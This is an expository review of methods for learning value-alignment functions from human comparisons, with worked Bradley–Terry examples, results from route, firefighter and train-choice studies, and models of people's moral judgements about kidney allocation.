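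The same method could produce a program for non-maleficence that ignores improvements, or one for autonomy that returns −1 as soon as the team breaks a single norm. People could still inspect such a program line by line, unlike a fitted neural network. But the tasks in that study yield long series of recorded choices, whereas the hospital planned for 450 assessments. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues had already named scarce data as a main challenge in learning from the hospital's cases, and a richer language for formulas makes it worse because more candidates can fit the same answers. A language model's associations with words like "frailty" and "harm" would also influence the search. They could lead to sensible formulas, but they could also fill gaps in the evidence with ideas that the hospital's doctors and nurses never expressed.

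## Linear and neural functions learned from comparisons

A designer can choose the general form of an alignment function in advance, rather than search for a formula, and let a computer fit its numbers to people's judgements. In the approach of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, an expert compares pairs of trajectories and states how much better one is than the other with respect to a single value, such as sustainability. A learning method then adjusts the function until its scores reproduce the expert's statements. The function can be linear, meaning a weighted sum of features, or a neural network, whose hidden layers (intermediate steps of calculation) let it combine features in more complicated ways.

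### Why observing the best choice is not enough

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, assuming that people choose the best action available. Watching experts would be easier than asking them for comparisons, but it provides little information about the options they reject.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of someone who always chooses action a when b and c are also available. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 for a, b and c would explain this behaviour, but so would scores of 3, 1 and 2. If a becomes unavailable, an agent with the first set of scores will choose b and an agent with the second set will choose c. Asking the person to compare b with c would show which agent is right, but watching them choose a more times would not.

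### Fitting a function to graded comparisons

The function scores each step of a trajectory from its features, and the method assumes that the trajectory's score is the sum of these scores.

For two trajectories τ and τ′, the expert gives a number y between 0 and 1. If y is 0.5, both promote the value equally. The closer y is to 1, the better τ is, and the closer it is to 0, the better τ′ is. The method links y to the true alignment function A by the Bradley–Terry formula, with y in place of the probability. A designer can therefore calculate the difference between the two scores from y:

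A(τ) − A(τ′) = ln(y / (1 − y))

If a sustainability expert compares the highway with the city route and gives a y of 0.69, the two routes' scores differ by ln(0.69 / 0.31), or 0.8.

During training, the network uses its current scores to calculate its own version of y, called p. The method then measures the error with the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −(y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p))

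If y is 0.69, the loss is lowest (0.619) when p is also 0.69. It rises to 0.693 if p is 0.5 and to 0.787 if p is 0.9, so the method penalises the network for predicting too large a difference as well as for predicting none.

After each batch of comparisons, the method takes a gradient step, which means that it changes the network's numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In a linear function, each comparison changes the weight of a feature by

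step size × (y − p) × (the feature's total for τ − its total for τ′)

Suppose a linear function for sustainability has two features, travel time and fuel consumption, both with a minus sign, and its weights start at zero. It gives the highway and the city route the same score, so p is 0.5. With a step size of 1, the comparison raises the weight of fuel by 0.19 × 0.8 = 0.152, as a designer would want. But it also changes the weight of time by 0.19 × (−0.3) = −0.057, because the highway takes longer. The function now gives slower trips a higher sustainability score, other things equal. Further comparisons can correct this, as long as the extra time and the fuel saved are not always in the same proportion.

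### What graded comparisons can recover

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove three propositions about this method. Proposition 1 says that if training reaches the lowest possible loss, the learned function R̂ gives every trajectory in the dataset its true score plus a constant:

R̂(τ) = R(τ) + C

This is because the loss is lowest when p equals y for every pair, which requires the learned difference between the two scores to be the true one. The proposition also requires a chain of comparisons to connect all the trajectories. If experts compare A with B and B with C, the difference between the scores of A and C follows. But if they compare only A with B and C with D, a different constant can be added to each pair's scores, so the scores of A and C are not comparable. The network must also be able to represent the true function.

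Proposition 2 concerns several values at once. Let **R** be the list of true scores for all the values and **R̂** the list of learned scores. If

**R**(τ) = b × **R̂**(τ) + **K**

for every trajectory, where b is a single positive number and **K** contains one constant for each value, then every weighted sum of the values ranks the trajectories the same way under both groundings. The constants add the same amount to every trajectory's total, and b stretches all the totals equally.

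The proposition is only that a common factor is sufficient, but different factors can change the ranking, as in the driver's choice. If the learned efficiency scores are twice as large as they should be, the weight above which the city route is preferred falls from 2.67 to 1.33, and the agent picks the wrong route for everyone whose weight is between the two. Whenever two values conflict over a pair of trajectories, scaling their scores by different factors reverses the ranking for some weights.

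The formula for y sets the same unit for every value, so graded comparisons avoid this problem if the experts use that unit too. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that people who cannot give a precise y could rate each trajectory on a scale from 1 to some maximum, and the designer could put the ratings into the formula in place of the true scores. But if the sustainability experts used a scale from 1 to 10 and the efficiency experts used one from 1 to 5, the sustainability scores could end up more than twice as spread out. Even with a common scale, one group might use the extremes more freely than the other. The designer would need to check that a one-point difference means about the same amount of each value, or correct for any mismatch when setting the weights.

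Propositions 1 and 2 cover only the trajectories in the dataset. Proposition 3 is stronger. It states that, for a weighted sum of p features, graded comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen trajectories are enough to score every other trajectory correctly.

Suppose that the comfort of a train journey depends only on its length and the number of changes. Three journeys are then enough:

| Journey | Hours | Changes | Expert's y for the first journey against this one |
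|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0 | – |
| Second | 3 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 0.88 |

A y of 0.73 corresponds to a difference of about 1, so an extra hour lowers the score by one point. A y of 0.88 corresponds to a difference of about 2, so a change lowers it by two points. The function is therefore −hours − 2 × changes. It can score journeys the expert has never seen, such as a direct journey of five hours (−5) and a journey of two and a half hours with one change (−4.5).

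Trajectories are "well-chosen" if, when each one's feature totals are listed in a row with a 1 at the end, no row is a weighted combination of the others. The three journeys above meet this condition, but journeys of two, three and four hours with zero, one and two changes respectively do not. An expert's answers about those would show that an extra hour and an extra change together lower the score by three points, but not how much each contributes.

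### Why "better or worse" does not secure the trade-offs

Most people find it easier to say which of two trajectories is better than to say by how much. If they say only which is better, y can only be 1, 0 or, for a tie, 0.5. When y is 1, the loss keeps falling as the difference between the scores grows, from 0.127 at a difference of 2 to 0.018 at a difference of 4. Training therefore keeps increasing the difference until it ends or the form of the function prevents it, so the size of the final difference depends on the training rather than the expert. If many people judged the same pair and disagreed, the percentages who chose each trajectory could be used to set y, but only under further assumptions about how people choose.

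In the supplement to their 2025 paper on the value systems of societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give an example of the resulting problem. In terms of routes, suppose the city route is best for efficiency, the highway is best for sustainability, and a ring road comes second for both. Both groundings below reproduce these rankings perfectly.

| | Grounding 1 (efficiency, sustainability) | Grounding 2 (efficiency, sustainability) |
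|---|---|---|
| City route | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Highway | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Ring road | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.7 |

Suppose a driver prefers the city route to the highway and the highway to the ring road. Under Grounding 1, weights of 0.6 for efficiency and 0.4 for sustainability give totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which match the driver's ranking. Under Grounding 2, no weights can match it, because the ring road's total is always an average of the other two routes' totals and so can never come last. A designer who had learned Grounding 2 would fail to fit the driver's weights, even though every answer about efficiency and sustainability was correct.

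To solve this, the researchers learn the alignment functions and the weights together. The driver's overall ranking then helps determine how far the ring road falls short on each value, which the better-or-worse answers did not determine. This requires the designer to assume that people combine values by a weighted sum, because a different rule could make Grounding 2 fit.

### Two simulated tests

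Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested graded comparisons in two simulated environments. They wrote the true alignment functions themselves, had a computer generate trajectories and calculate the exact y for each pair, and trained a separate function for each value. They repeated every experiment ten times.

In the first environment, drivers cross a 714-segment road network based on part of Shanghai. In the second, a firefighter decides what to do in a burning high-rise building. The firefighter's two values are professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means trying to save lives at all costs.

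| | Road network | Firefighters |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Sustainability, comfort, efficiency | Professionalism, proximity |
| Inputs | Fuel use, discomfort and travel time | State of the fire, the building and the firefighter, plus the chosen action |
| Form of the function | One linear layer | Three hidden layers of 50, 100 and 50 units |
| Trajectories | 2,500 | 9,000 |
| Comparisons | 7,000 | 10,000 |
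| Preferences reproduced | 100% | 98.7% to 99.5% |

The percentages in the last row show how often the learned functions ranked pairs of trajectories in the same way as the true functions. The researchers drew 1,000 random pairs, combined the values with several sets of weights, and counted differences of up to 0.04 as ties. This is a good test of the trade-offs, because a function that stretched one value more than another would rank some pairs wrongly. In both environments, the learned functions were also accurate enough for the researchers to infer simulated agents' weights from their behaviour later in the study.

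The perfect result for the road network is less impressive than it looks, because the true scores for sustainability, comfort and efficiency were each taken directly from one of the three inputs. For sustainability, the score was fuel use with a minus sign. The researchers also required the weights in each function to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so training only had to identify which input was the value. According to Proposition 3, four well-chosen trajectories could have been enough. The experiment confirms that the training works when the designer has already measured the value, but measuring it is usually the hard part. For comfort, for example, the researchers assumed that faster roads are less comfortable.

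The firefighter task was a harder test because the true scores depend on combinations of inputs. Gathering information about the building scores 1 for professionalism if the firefighter knows little about it, but −1 if they already know it well. Containing a fire scores 0.8 in both cases. A linear function that adds one amount for the action and another for the state of the building cannot represent this, because the difference between two actions' scores would have to be the same in every state. The neural network's hidden layers allow that difference to change from one state to another.

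The functions ranked whole trajectories almost perfectly, but the learned scores for single actions were noticeably less accurate than in the road network. Each trajectory in the firefighter test has 50 steps, so errors in individual steps can cancel out. An agent that judges a single action, such as whether to evacuate someone now, may therefore make more mistakes than one would expect from the figure of 98.7%.

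One of the true functions also appears to contain an error. The researchers write that evacuating people may not be very professional when the fire is intense and the firefighter knows little about the building. But their formula for the professionalism of an evacuation is 1 − 0.2 × fire intensity − 0.1 × knowledge, where knowledge is 0 if poor and 1 if good. With a fire intensity of 3, the evacuation scores 0.4 if the firefighter knows little about the building and 0.3 if they know it well, which is the reverse of what the researchers describe. A network that learned this formula perfectly would still get a perfect score, because the test measures agreement with the formula, not with anyone's idea of professionalism.

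The simulated experts were also far more precise than people could be. Scores for a single step range from −1 to 1, so the totals for two trajectories of 50 steps can differ by 10 points or more. A computer can record the tiny changes in y near the top of the scale, where a person would probably say "much better". At one minute per comparison, people would also need 167 hours to make 10,000 comparisons. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that the need for human experts limits the amount of training data, and that they don't know how well their results would carry over to real data.

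### Simpler answers and repeated questions

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the demands on the people who compare trajectories. Their simulated agents answer only "better", "worse" or "equal" for each value and for their overall preference. The method learns the alignment functions and the agents' weights together. It also keeps collecting comparisons during training, using trajectories that the learning system has just produced.

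In a smaller version of the firefighter environment, the learned functions reproduced 97% of the agents' judgements about professionalism and 95% of those about proximity. In a second environment, a car has to reach its destination (achievement) without endangering pedestrians (safety) or driving over bumps (comfort). The learned functions reproduced 89% of the judgements about achievement, 88% of those about safety and 75% of those about comfort.

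An earlier version of the method, which learned from a fixed set of comparisons, reproduced about 86% of the judgements about each of the firefighters' values, but the behaviour it led to was useless. The researchers trained firefighters to maximise the learned scores and measured the results by hypervolume, which is higher when a set of strategies achieves more of both values. Training on the true scores gave a hypervolume of 40.5, and the new method reached 39.0. The earlier version scored 0, which means that none of its strategies achieved a positive total for both values.

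A function can therefore agree with most comparisons and still lead an agent to act badly. An agent looks for the trajectories with the highest scores, and the function may overrate these because the training data contained nothing like them. Asking people about such trajectories lets them correct the function. However, the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from better questions, because the new method also received more answers.

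### Real choices with constructed values

The 2025 paper by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues uses choices made by real people in a Swiss survey. Each of 388 travellers chose between two train connections nine times, giving 3,492 choices in total. The connections differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the time between one train and the next).

The travellers were asked only which connection they would take, not which was more comfortable or efficient, so the researchers constructed those judgements. They counted the faster connection as more time-efficient and the cheaper one as more cost-efficient. They counted a connection as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter headway. If it was better in only one of these respects, which happened in 28% of cases, they let the network determine which connection was more comfortable.

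The three networks, one for each value, reproduced all the constructed judgements. With a single set of weights for all travellers, the combined score also predicted 80.7% of their choices on average. When the researchers trained the alignment functions alone and then fitted the weights, the functions again reproduced every judgement, but the combined score predicted only 75.0% of the choices. The ring road problem therefore also occurs in real data, since two groundings can reproduce the same judgements about each value but differ in how well they predict people's overall choices.

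However, the joint method oddly gave comfort 99% of the weight and time and cost almost none. The researchers suspect that this happened because they had not specified which connection was more comfortable in 28% of cases. The comfort network received all four features, including time and cost, so in those cases it could give a higher "comfort" score to whichever connection people chose, even if they chose it because it was cheap. If so, the function labeled "comfort" partly measures something else, even though it passes every test of comfort in the dataset.

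The researchers also trained an ordinary reward model, which predicts choices without representing any values. It had the same network architecture and predicted about 96% of the choices. But its internal scores agreed with the constructed judgements about time, cost and comfort only about half the time or less, as expected, since nothing in the training linked the scores to those values. A designer therefore cannot assume that a network's parts represent the values behind choices just because the network predicts those choices well.

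### Choosing the inputs

The comfort network might have behaved better if it had received only headway and the number of changes. It could then have rewarded cheap connections only where they also tended to have fewer changes or more frequent trains. Restricting the inputs applies Sierra and colleagues' principle that a function should use only the properties that matter to its value. It also makes a neural network easier to check, because a designer who cannot interpret the weights still knows what information the network lacks. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues list the difficulty of interpreting their learned alignment functions as a limitation of their work.

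If a function lacks a feature that matters, it cannot distinguish options that differ only in that feature. This is true of both linear functions and deep neural networks, because any function gives the same score to options with the same features. For example, a comfort function without information about crowding scores an empty train and an otherwise identical full one the same. More comparisons will not fix this, but they can reveal it. If people consistently prefer one of two options that have the same features, an input is missing.

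Listing the relevant features by hand is much harder for actions described in words. An alternative is to use a language model to represent each description as a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions have similar numbers. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) was an early test of whether it helps if the model's measure of similarity resembles people's judgments of similarity.

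The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a coin from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver. Two hundred people rated how similar the actions were, and another 200 each rated them from 0 to 100 for one of ten qualities, including morality, fairness, honesty and loyalty. The researchers then averaged the answers of the 20 raters for each quality.

A simple learning agent then had to find highly rated actions. In each of 1,000 rounds, it chose from ten actions and received a score close to the human rating. Its only information about the actions beforehand was how similar they were to each other, according to one of 20 language models. It predicted an action's rating by combining the ratings of actions it had already tried, based on how similar they were to that action. If the model's similarity score for theft and refusing to pay is high, a low rating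 for one also lowers the prediction for the other. The agent learned from 25 actions, and the researchers then tested it on the other 25.

Agents generally did better on the new actions if their language model's similarity judgements were closer to people's. The correlation was 0.63 for morality, 0.41 for honesty and 0.35 for fairness. The exception was difficulty, at −0.24, perhaps because what people find difficult depends on their own abilities. The experiment compared only 20 models, which also differed in other ways, so the weaker correlations are not strong evidence that human-like similarity judgements themselves improved performance.

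A control experiment compared two measures of similarity. When the agent used people's similarity ratings, the new actions it chose had an average morality rating of 71, and it chose an action rated below 50 about 18 times in 1,000 rounds. When similarity depended only on the length of the descriptions, the average fell to 52 and the number of choices rated below 50 rose to 438. The learning method and the moral ratings were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the representation.

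The task is too easy for language models that can choose actions directly. Wynn and colleagues also let nine chat models play the game, and even the worst averaged fewer than three immoral actions. But any function that has to generalise from a few judgements still faces the underlying problem. The experiment used one set of similarity ratings for all ten qualities, although similarity depends on the value in question. Collecting a raffle prize and giving first prize to someone who stole a costume design both involve prizes, but differ greatly in fairness. A representation that places them close together would encourage wrong generalisations about fairness, even if most people would call them similar.

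Learned representations also lack some of the advantages of a linear function with named features. A designer can interpret a weight for travel time, but not a weight for the 212th number in a language model's representation. Learned representations also need more data. Proposition 3 requires at least three trajectories for two named features, but would require at least 769 for a representation of 768 numbers. The result would still depend on the true function being a weighted sum of those numbers. Named features are the better choice if people can name the few properties that matter and the designer can measure them. Learned representations are more useful when the properties are too varied to list.

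### When the meaning depends on context

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) describes values as highly sensitive to the context in which a system operates. Context can change how much a value matters or what it means, and these two effects need different functions.

Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025), in *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, propose a way to represent changes in importance. A person's score for an option e in context c is

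A(c, e) = W(c) · G(e)

where G(e) contains the option's scores for all the values, W(c) contains the person's weights in that context, and the dot means that each score is multiplied by its weight before adding up the results. A traveller might give speed more weight on a business trip than on holiday, although the route is equally fast in both cases. To avoid absurd results, such as different weights at 9:00 and 9:01, the researchers suggest limiting the number of contexts or using readable rules to define them. They had not yet built or tested the system.

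In this proposal G does not depend on c, so each value means the same thing in every context. That would not work for uHelp, where the alignment function itself needs the context as an input because fairness meant balanced give and take in one community and an even division of work in another.

Adding the context to a linear function as another feature would leave the ranking of options within each context unchanged, because a feature for "community of older people" would add the same amount to every option in that community. The designer would have to multiply the context by the other features, so that the weight of give and take can differ between communities, or fit a separate function for each community. With separate linear functions of p features, each context needs at least p + 1 trajectories of its own. A neural network with hidden layers can learn such interactions by itself, as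 it did for the firefighters, where the professionalism of an action depended on the state of the building. However, the inputs must include the context, and the comparisons must cover enough combinations of contexts and options.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues name context-dependent groundings as a challenge for future work, but the data they plan to collect would not show when one is needed. They would record the context when a person states an overall preference, but not when an expert compares two options with respect to a single value. If experts judged the same pair of options in several contexts, a designer could tell whether to change the weights or the grounding. If people's overall preferences change with the context but the experts' answers about fairness do not, different weights may be enough. If the experts' answers change too, the alignment function for fairness has to change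 with the context.

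## Thresholds, diminishing returns and interactions in human judgement

A linear function assumes that each extra unit of a feature counts as much as the one before it, whatever the other features are. People often don't judge this way. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should receive a donated kidney. The participants imagined joining a hospital committee that was writing the rules. They said which facts about a patient should count, then thought aloud while choosing one patient from each of three pairs.

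Ten of the 20 interviewees used thresholds or treated a feature in some other non-linear way. Three counted dependents only as present or absent, and one explained that the suffering is enormous whether one child or two lose a parent. Four counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years. The interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, so a patient who had waited that long seemed to be in danger.

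Seven participants ignored a feature they considered relevant if the two patients differed only slightly in it. Others described interactions, where the importance of one feature depends on another. Two said that dependents matter only if the dependents or the patient are young. Another preferred a patient who had a dependent and would gain 10 years to a patient who had no dependents and would gain 20, because 10 years could be the difference between leaving behind a child and leaving behind a young adult.

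The interviews also partly support weighted sums. When the interviewers described five strategies, most participants said that giving each feature a weight and adding up the weights came closest to their own, and if-then rules came second. But they could only say which features weighed more, not by how much. Weighing and adding may therefore fairly describe the last step, after people have simplified the features.

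Four participants changed their opinions during the interview, including one who first said that a patient's ability to work should not matter and later used it as a sign of quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgements. The study had 20 participants, each given three pairs, so it shows that people judge in these ways but not how common each way is. The reasons people give for a judgement are not always the ones that led to it.

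### One pair of patients, several rules

Keswani and colleagues took two of their pairs from an earlier study. For that study, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. One of the pairs looked like this:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 25 | 20 |
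| Dependents | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 |
| Weekly working hours after the transplant | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight |

Fourteen of the 20 interviewees chose patient A. One of them used a tallying heuristic, counting the features that favour each patient. A is ahead on years of life, dependents and weight, and B on waiting time and working hours, so A wins three to two. Pure tallying ignores the size of each advantage, so A would get the same point for gaining 21 years as for gaining 40. This interviewee also said that dependents and years of life weighed more.

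Another interviewee also chose A, but by using thresholds. Both patients had dependents, and the interviewee considered the two-year difference in waiting time too small to matter, so the choice depended on the five extra years of life.

If A had only one dependent, the patients would tie at two points each, but the second interviewee's reasoning would still favour A. The exact cut-off can matter too. A point for waiting at least five years goes to both patients, but a point for waiting more than six years goes only to B.

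### Editing features before comparing them

Cousins and colleagues build a hypothesis class around this kind of reasoning. In the first stage, an editing rule transforms each feature. It might leave the number unchanged, ignore it, replace it with a yes or no, or take its logarithm so that each extra year of life counts for less than the last. In the second stage, the model compares the edited features of the two patients. In its simplest form, the model is

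score(patient) = e₁(feature 1) + e₂(feature 2) + … + e_d(feature d)

P(A preferred to B) = σ(score(A) − score(B))

where each e is the editing function for one feature, d is the number of features, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns a difference in scores into a probability. The Bradley–Terry formula is one such function. Statisticians call a score of this kind a generalised additive model. It is a sum, but each term can be a curve or a step instead of a straight line.

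To represent an interaction, the designer chooses one or more condition features and lets the other editing functions depend on them. For example, the function for years of life could have one shape for patients with dependents and another for patients without.

This flexibility requires more data. With four features that each have three levels, a linear function has four numbers to fit. A separate curve for each feature needs eight, because each curve has two steps. With one condition feature, the total is 20. Cousins and colleagues therefore allow only one condition feature for real participants, and they penalise differences between the curves for its different values. They also require each curve to be monotonic, so it may rise or fall but not both. Such a curve can represent a threshold or diminishing returns, but not the view that normal weight is better than both underweight and obesity.

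*AllotNet* (2026), a model of moral choices about humanitarian aid, represents interactions by combining several readable lists of weights. A "gate" uses the observed circumstances to determine how much each list counts.

### What each axiom adds

Cousins and colleagues also try to derive their model from general assumptions, or axioms, about the probability that a person chooses one option over another:

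- Complementarity: the order in which the options appear makes no difference. If someone chooses A over B 70% of the time, they choose B over A 30% of the time.
- Weak transitivity: the probabilities for A against B and for B against C are enough to calculate the probability for A against C, by a rule without sudden jumps.
- Codomain span: for any option and any probability between 0 and 1, there is another option that produces exactly that probability.
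- Non-interactive compositionality: if two features of an option change, the effect of both changes together can be calculated from the effect of each one alone.
- Conditionally interactive compositionality: the same holds, but only for changes to features that are not condition features.

According to their theorems, each step narrows the form of the function:

| Assumptions | Resulting form |
|---|---|
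| Complementarity | Some function of a difference between two scores |
| Adding weak transitivity and codomain span | An S-shaped function of that difference |
| Adding non-interactive compositionality | Each score is a sum of single-feature functions |
| Using the conditional version instead | The terms of the sum can depend on the condition features |
| Adding linearity to the non-interactive version | Each term is a weight times a feature |

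The first result rules out almost nothing, as Cousins and colleagues recognise, because the scores at this stage are only labels. If three patients have the scores 1, 2 and 4, the differences between them are 1, 2 and 3. Each difference identifies one pair, so a function of the difference can assign any probability to that pair. Even someone who prefers the first patient to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first would fit this form perfectly.

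Weak transitivity and codomain span make the scores more like amounts of value. For example, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that someone who chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time will choose A over C about 88% of the time.

The axiom is stronger than its name suggests, because it rules out people who ignore small differences. Suppose someone is evenly split between patients who have waited three and five years, and between patients who have waited five and seven. Comparisons among three identical patients all produce even splits, so under the axiom any two even splits in a row must produce a third. The person must then also be evenly split between three and seven years and, by the same reasoning, between any two waiting times that two-year steps can connect. Seven of the 20 interviewees reported ignoring small differences, which the model cannot represent exactly.

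Codomain span is mostly a technical condition, but it fails for the kidney data. The first of the two studies has only 81 possible patients, too few to cover every probability between 0 and 1. In that setting, the theorems that depend on this axiom motivate the model but don't prove that the participants' judgements have its form.

Non-interactive compositionality is meant to make the score a sum, so that having a dependent adds the same amount whether the patient gains 10 years or 30. The axiom as worded does not guarantee this. Suppose every patient has some points for need and some for benefit, and the odds of choosing one patient over another equal the ratio of their total points. For a patient with one point for each, raising need to 3 doubles the total, raising benefit to 5 triples it, and doing both quadruples it. The combined ratio is always the sum of the two separate ratios minus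 one (2 + 3 − 1 = 4), so it can be calculated from the separate effects alone, which satisfies the axiom. The other axioms hold too. But if the score were a sum of single-feature functions, the two ratios would have to multiply, giving 6.

Deriving a sum requires assuming that changing one feature shifts the score by the same amount whatever the values of the others. This is reasonable in some settings, but it comes close to assuming the additive form from the start.

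Logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a choice between two options, uses the Bradley–Terry formula for σ and also requires every editing function to multiply its feature by a fixed weight. The earlier axioms don't imply this requirement, so a designer who chooses logistic regression is adding an assumption that the interviewees who treated dependents as a yes-or-no matter would reject.

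### A simulated decision-maker

To test whether the method can recover a known rule, Cousins and colleagues programmed five simulated decision-makers with heuristics from the interviews. The first, DM1, gives a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to each patient with any dependents, and a point to each patient who has waited for more than six years. For the pair above, the points are:

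| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| More years of life gained | 1 | 0 |
| Any dependents | 1 | 1 |
| Over six years on the waiting list | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 |

DM1 then subtracts B's total from A's, adds a random number drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and chooses A if the result is above zero. Here the totals are equal, so DM1 chooses A half the time. If B had waited six years instead of seven, A would be one point ahead and DM1 would choose A 84% of the time.

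The fitted curve for dependents shows the increase between none and one, and the curve for waiting time shows the increase after six years. Logistic regression can only fit a straight line to each. The two-stage model correctly predicted 76% of DM1's choices in the test data, compared with 74% for logistic regression and 68% for a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. These figures look low because DM1's choices are partly random. Even someone who knew the rule would predict only 84% of choices correctly when one patient is a point ahead, and half when the totals are equal.

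DM1's point for more years of life depends on the other patient, so it is not an editing rule. DM1 gives one point for 10 years over 5 and one for 20 over 10, but also only one for 20 over 5. To match the first two comparisons, a model that edits each number separately and then subtracts must give two points for the third, so the fitted curve can only approximate this part of the rule.

The problem is worse for DM5, who uses pure tallying. Consider three patients with the same criminal record, which is the fourth feature in the simulation:

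| | Years of life gained | Dependents | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient X | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Patient Y | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Patient Z | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Patient X beats patient Y on years of life and dependents, Y beats patient Z on years of life and waiting time, and Z beats X on dependents and waiting time. Giving each patient a single score cannot reproduce this cycle. Cousins and colleagues report that their model predicted better than logistic regression and a neural network for every simulated decision-maker except DM5, and such cycles are a likely reason. They call the second stage of their fitted model tallying, but it averages the edited scores rather than counting how many features favour each patient.

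### Accuracy and readable curves

Cousins and colleagues then used choices that Boerstler and colleagues had collected from real people. In Study One, 15 participants with usable data gave about 383 answers each, comparing patients by dependents, decades of life gained, daily alcoholic drinks before diagnosis and past crimes. In Study Two, 40 participants gave about 330 answers each, comparing patients by the five features in the first table. The five simulated decision-makers made 1,000 choices each. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person, using 70% of the answers for training and the rest for testing, and repeated this 20 times with different splits.

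| Average accuracy | Study One | Study Two | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Generalised additive model with smooth curves | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

For real people, the two-stage model was about as accurate as logistic regression. The difference of 0.01 in Study Two is small next to the variation between participants, which had a standard deviation of about 0.05. The two-stage model was clearly better only on the simulated data, where the true rules contain thresholds. An ordinary additive model came close to it on that data, at 0.88, but did worse than logistic regression on the real data. Curves that can bend freely may fit chance patterns in a few hundred answers, and requiring them to be monotonic helps prevent this.

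Logistic regression had one advantage in the comparison. The researchers gave it the differences between the two patients' features, which built in the fact that the patients' order was irrelevant. The decision tree and the neural network received each patient's features separately and had to learn this from the data.

People's inconsistency also limits how accurate any model can be. In Boerstler and colleagues' study, participants chose their usual patient in the pair above only 86% of the time, compared with 99% or more in pairs where almost everyone agreed. A model that knew everyone's usual answer would still get about one in seven answers wrong for this pair. Difficult pairs best reveal how someone makes trade-offs, but people also answer them least reliably.

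The case for the two-stage model therefore depends more on what its curves show. Cousins and colleagues give the example of P4, a participant in Study One. According to the fitted curves, dependents and drinking mattered most to P4, and past crimes hardly mattered. Going from no dependents to one made much more difference than going from one to two. Extra decades of life counted only for patients without dependents. If two patients differed only in that one would gain one decade and the other three, P4 would prefer the second if neither had dependents, but would have no preference if each had one.

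The model predicted 78% of P4's choices, compared with 76% for logistic regression and 70% for a decision tree. Assuming a typical number of answers, the two-point lead over logistic regression is about two answers in a test set of 115. Logistic regression showed only which features mattered most and least to P4. The decision tree was less accurate and missed some other details, but it also captured the interaction between dependents and decades of life, so the new method wasn't needed to find that interaction.

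Cousins and colleagues call their models "cognitively faithful", meaning that they match how people decide. The simulations are good evidence that the method can recover thresholds from a realistic number of choices, because the researchers knew the true rules. But they also designed the model with such rules in mind, and its performance relative to the other methods was worst on the rule that least fitted its assumptions. *AllotNet* has the same kind of support, from a synthetic population whose rules its designers had chosen.

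There is much less evidence for real people. The curves for P4 are a readable hypothesis about how P4 decides, but P4 never saw them. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that their claims about interpretability need user studies. Researchers could ask P4 to choose between patients who each have one dependent and differ only in how many decades they would gain. If P4 consistently chose the patient who would gain more, the interaction in the fitted model would be wrong.

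### Considered judgements and shortcuts

A model that reproduces a heuristic may also reproduce a mistake. People use heuristics to save effort, and someone who leaves working hours out of a decision to make it easier may still want an AI system to consider them, because it can easily process another number.

The interviewees' reasons help to separate these cases. The participant who treated dependents as a yes-or-no matter gave a moral reason, that losing a parent is terrible however many children it happens to. That reason would still hold with more time or computing power, so the threshold belongs in the function. The threshold at five years of waiting depended on how long patients can live on dialysis. If they could live for 20 years, the same people would presumably move the threshold, so a better function would replace it with the patient's expected survival on dialysis. Another interviewee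 said they chose the patient with more years to live because they could not decide, which is weak evidence that years of life should always settle such cases.

The three kinds of reasoning could all produce the same pattern of choices, so a designer who has only the choices cannot tell whether they came from a principle or a fallback, no matter how well the curve fits them.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems approximate the agreements that rational parties would reach, using heuristics that trade accuracy for less effort. On that view, a system should replace a heuristic when it has the resources for a better approximation. This suits the waiting-list threshold well but the yes-or-no view of dependents less well, because the participant who held that view saw the threshold as part of what a fair decision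 meant.

In *Position*, Keswani and colleagues instead target the way a person would reason with enough time and information. Over a quarter of their survey participants considered this essential in AI systems for kidney allocation and self-driving cars, and another quarter considered it very desirable. The researchers note that people may want a system to avoid the biases and shortcuts they fall into under stress or fatigue. They give the example of a hiring manager who says they value candidates from varied educational backgrounds but mostly picks graduates of elite universities. They suggest showing the manager this conflict and asking whether to change the model or the decision.

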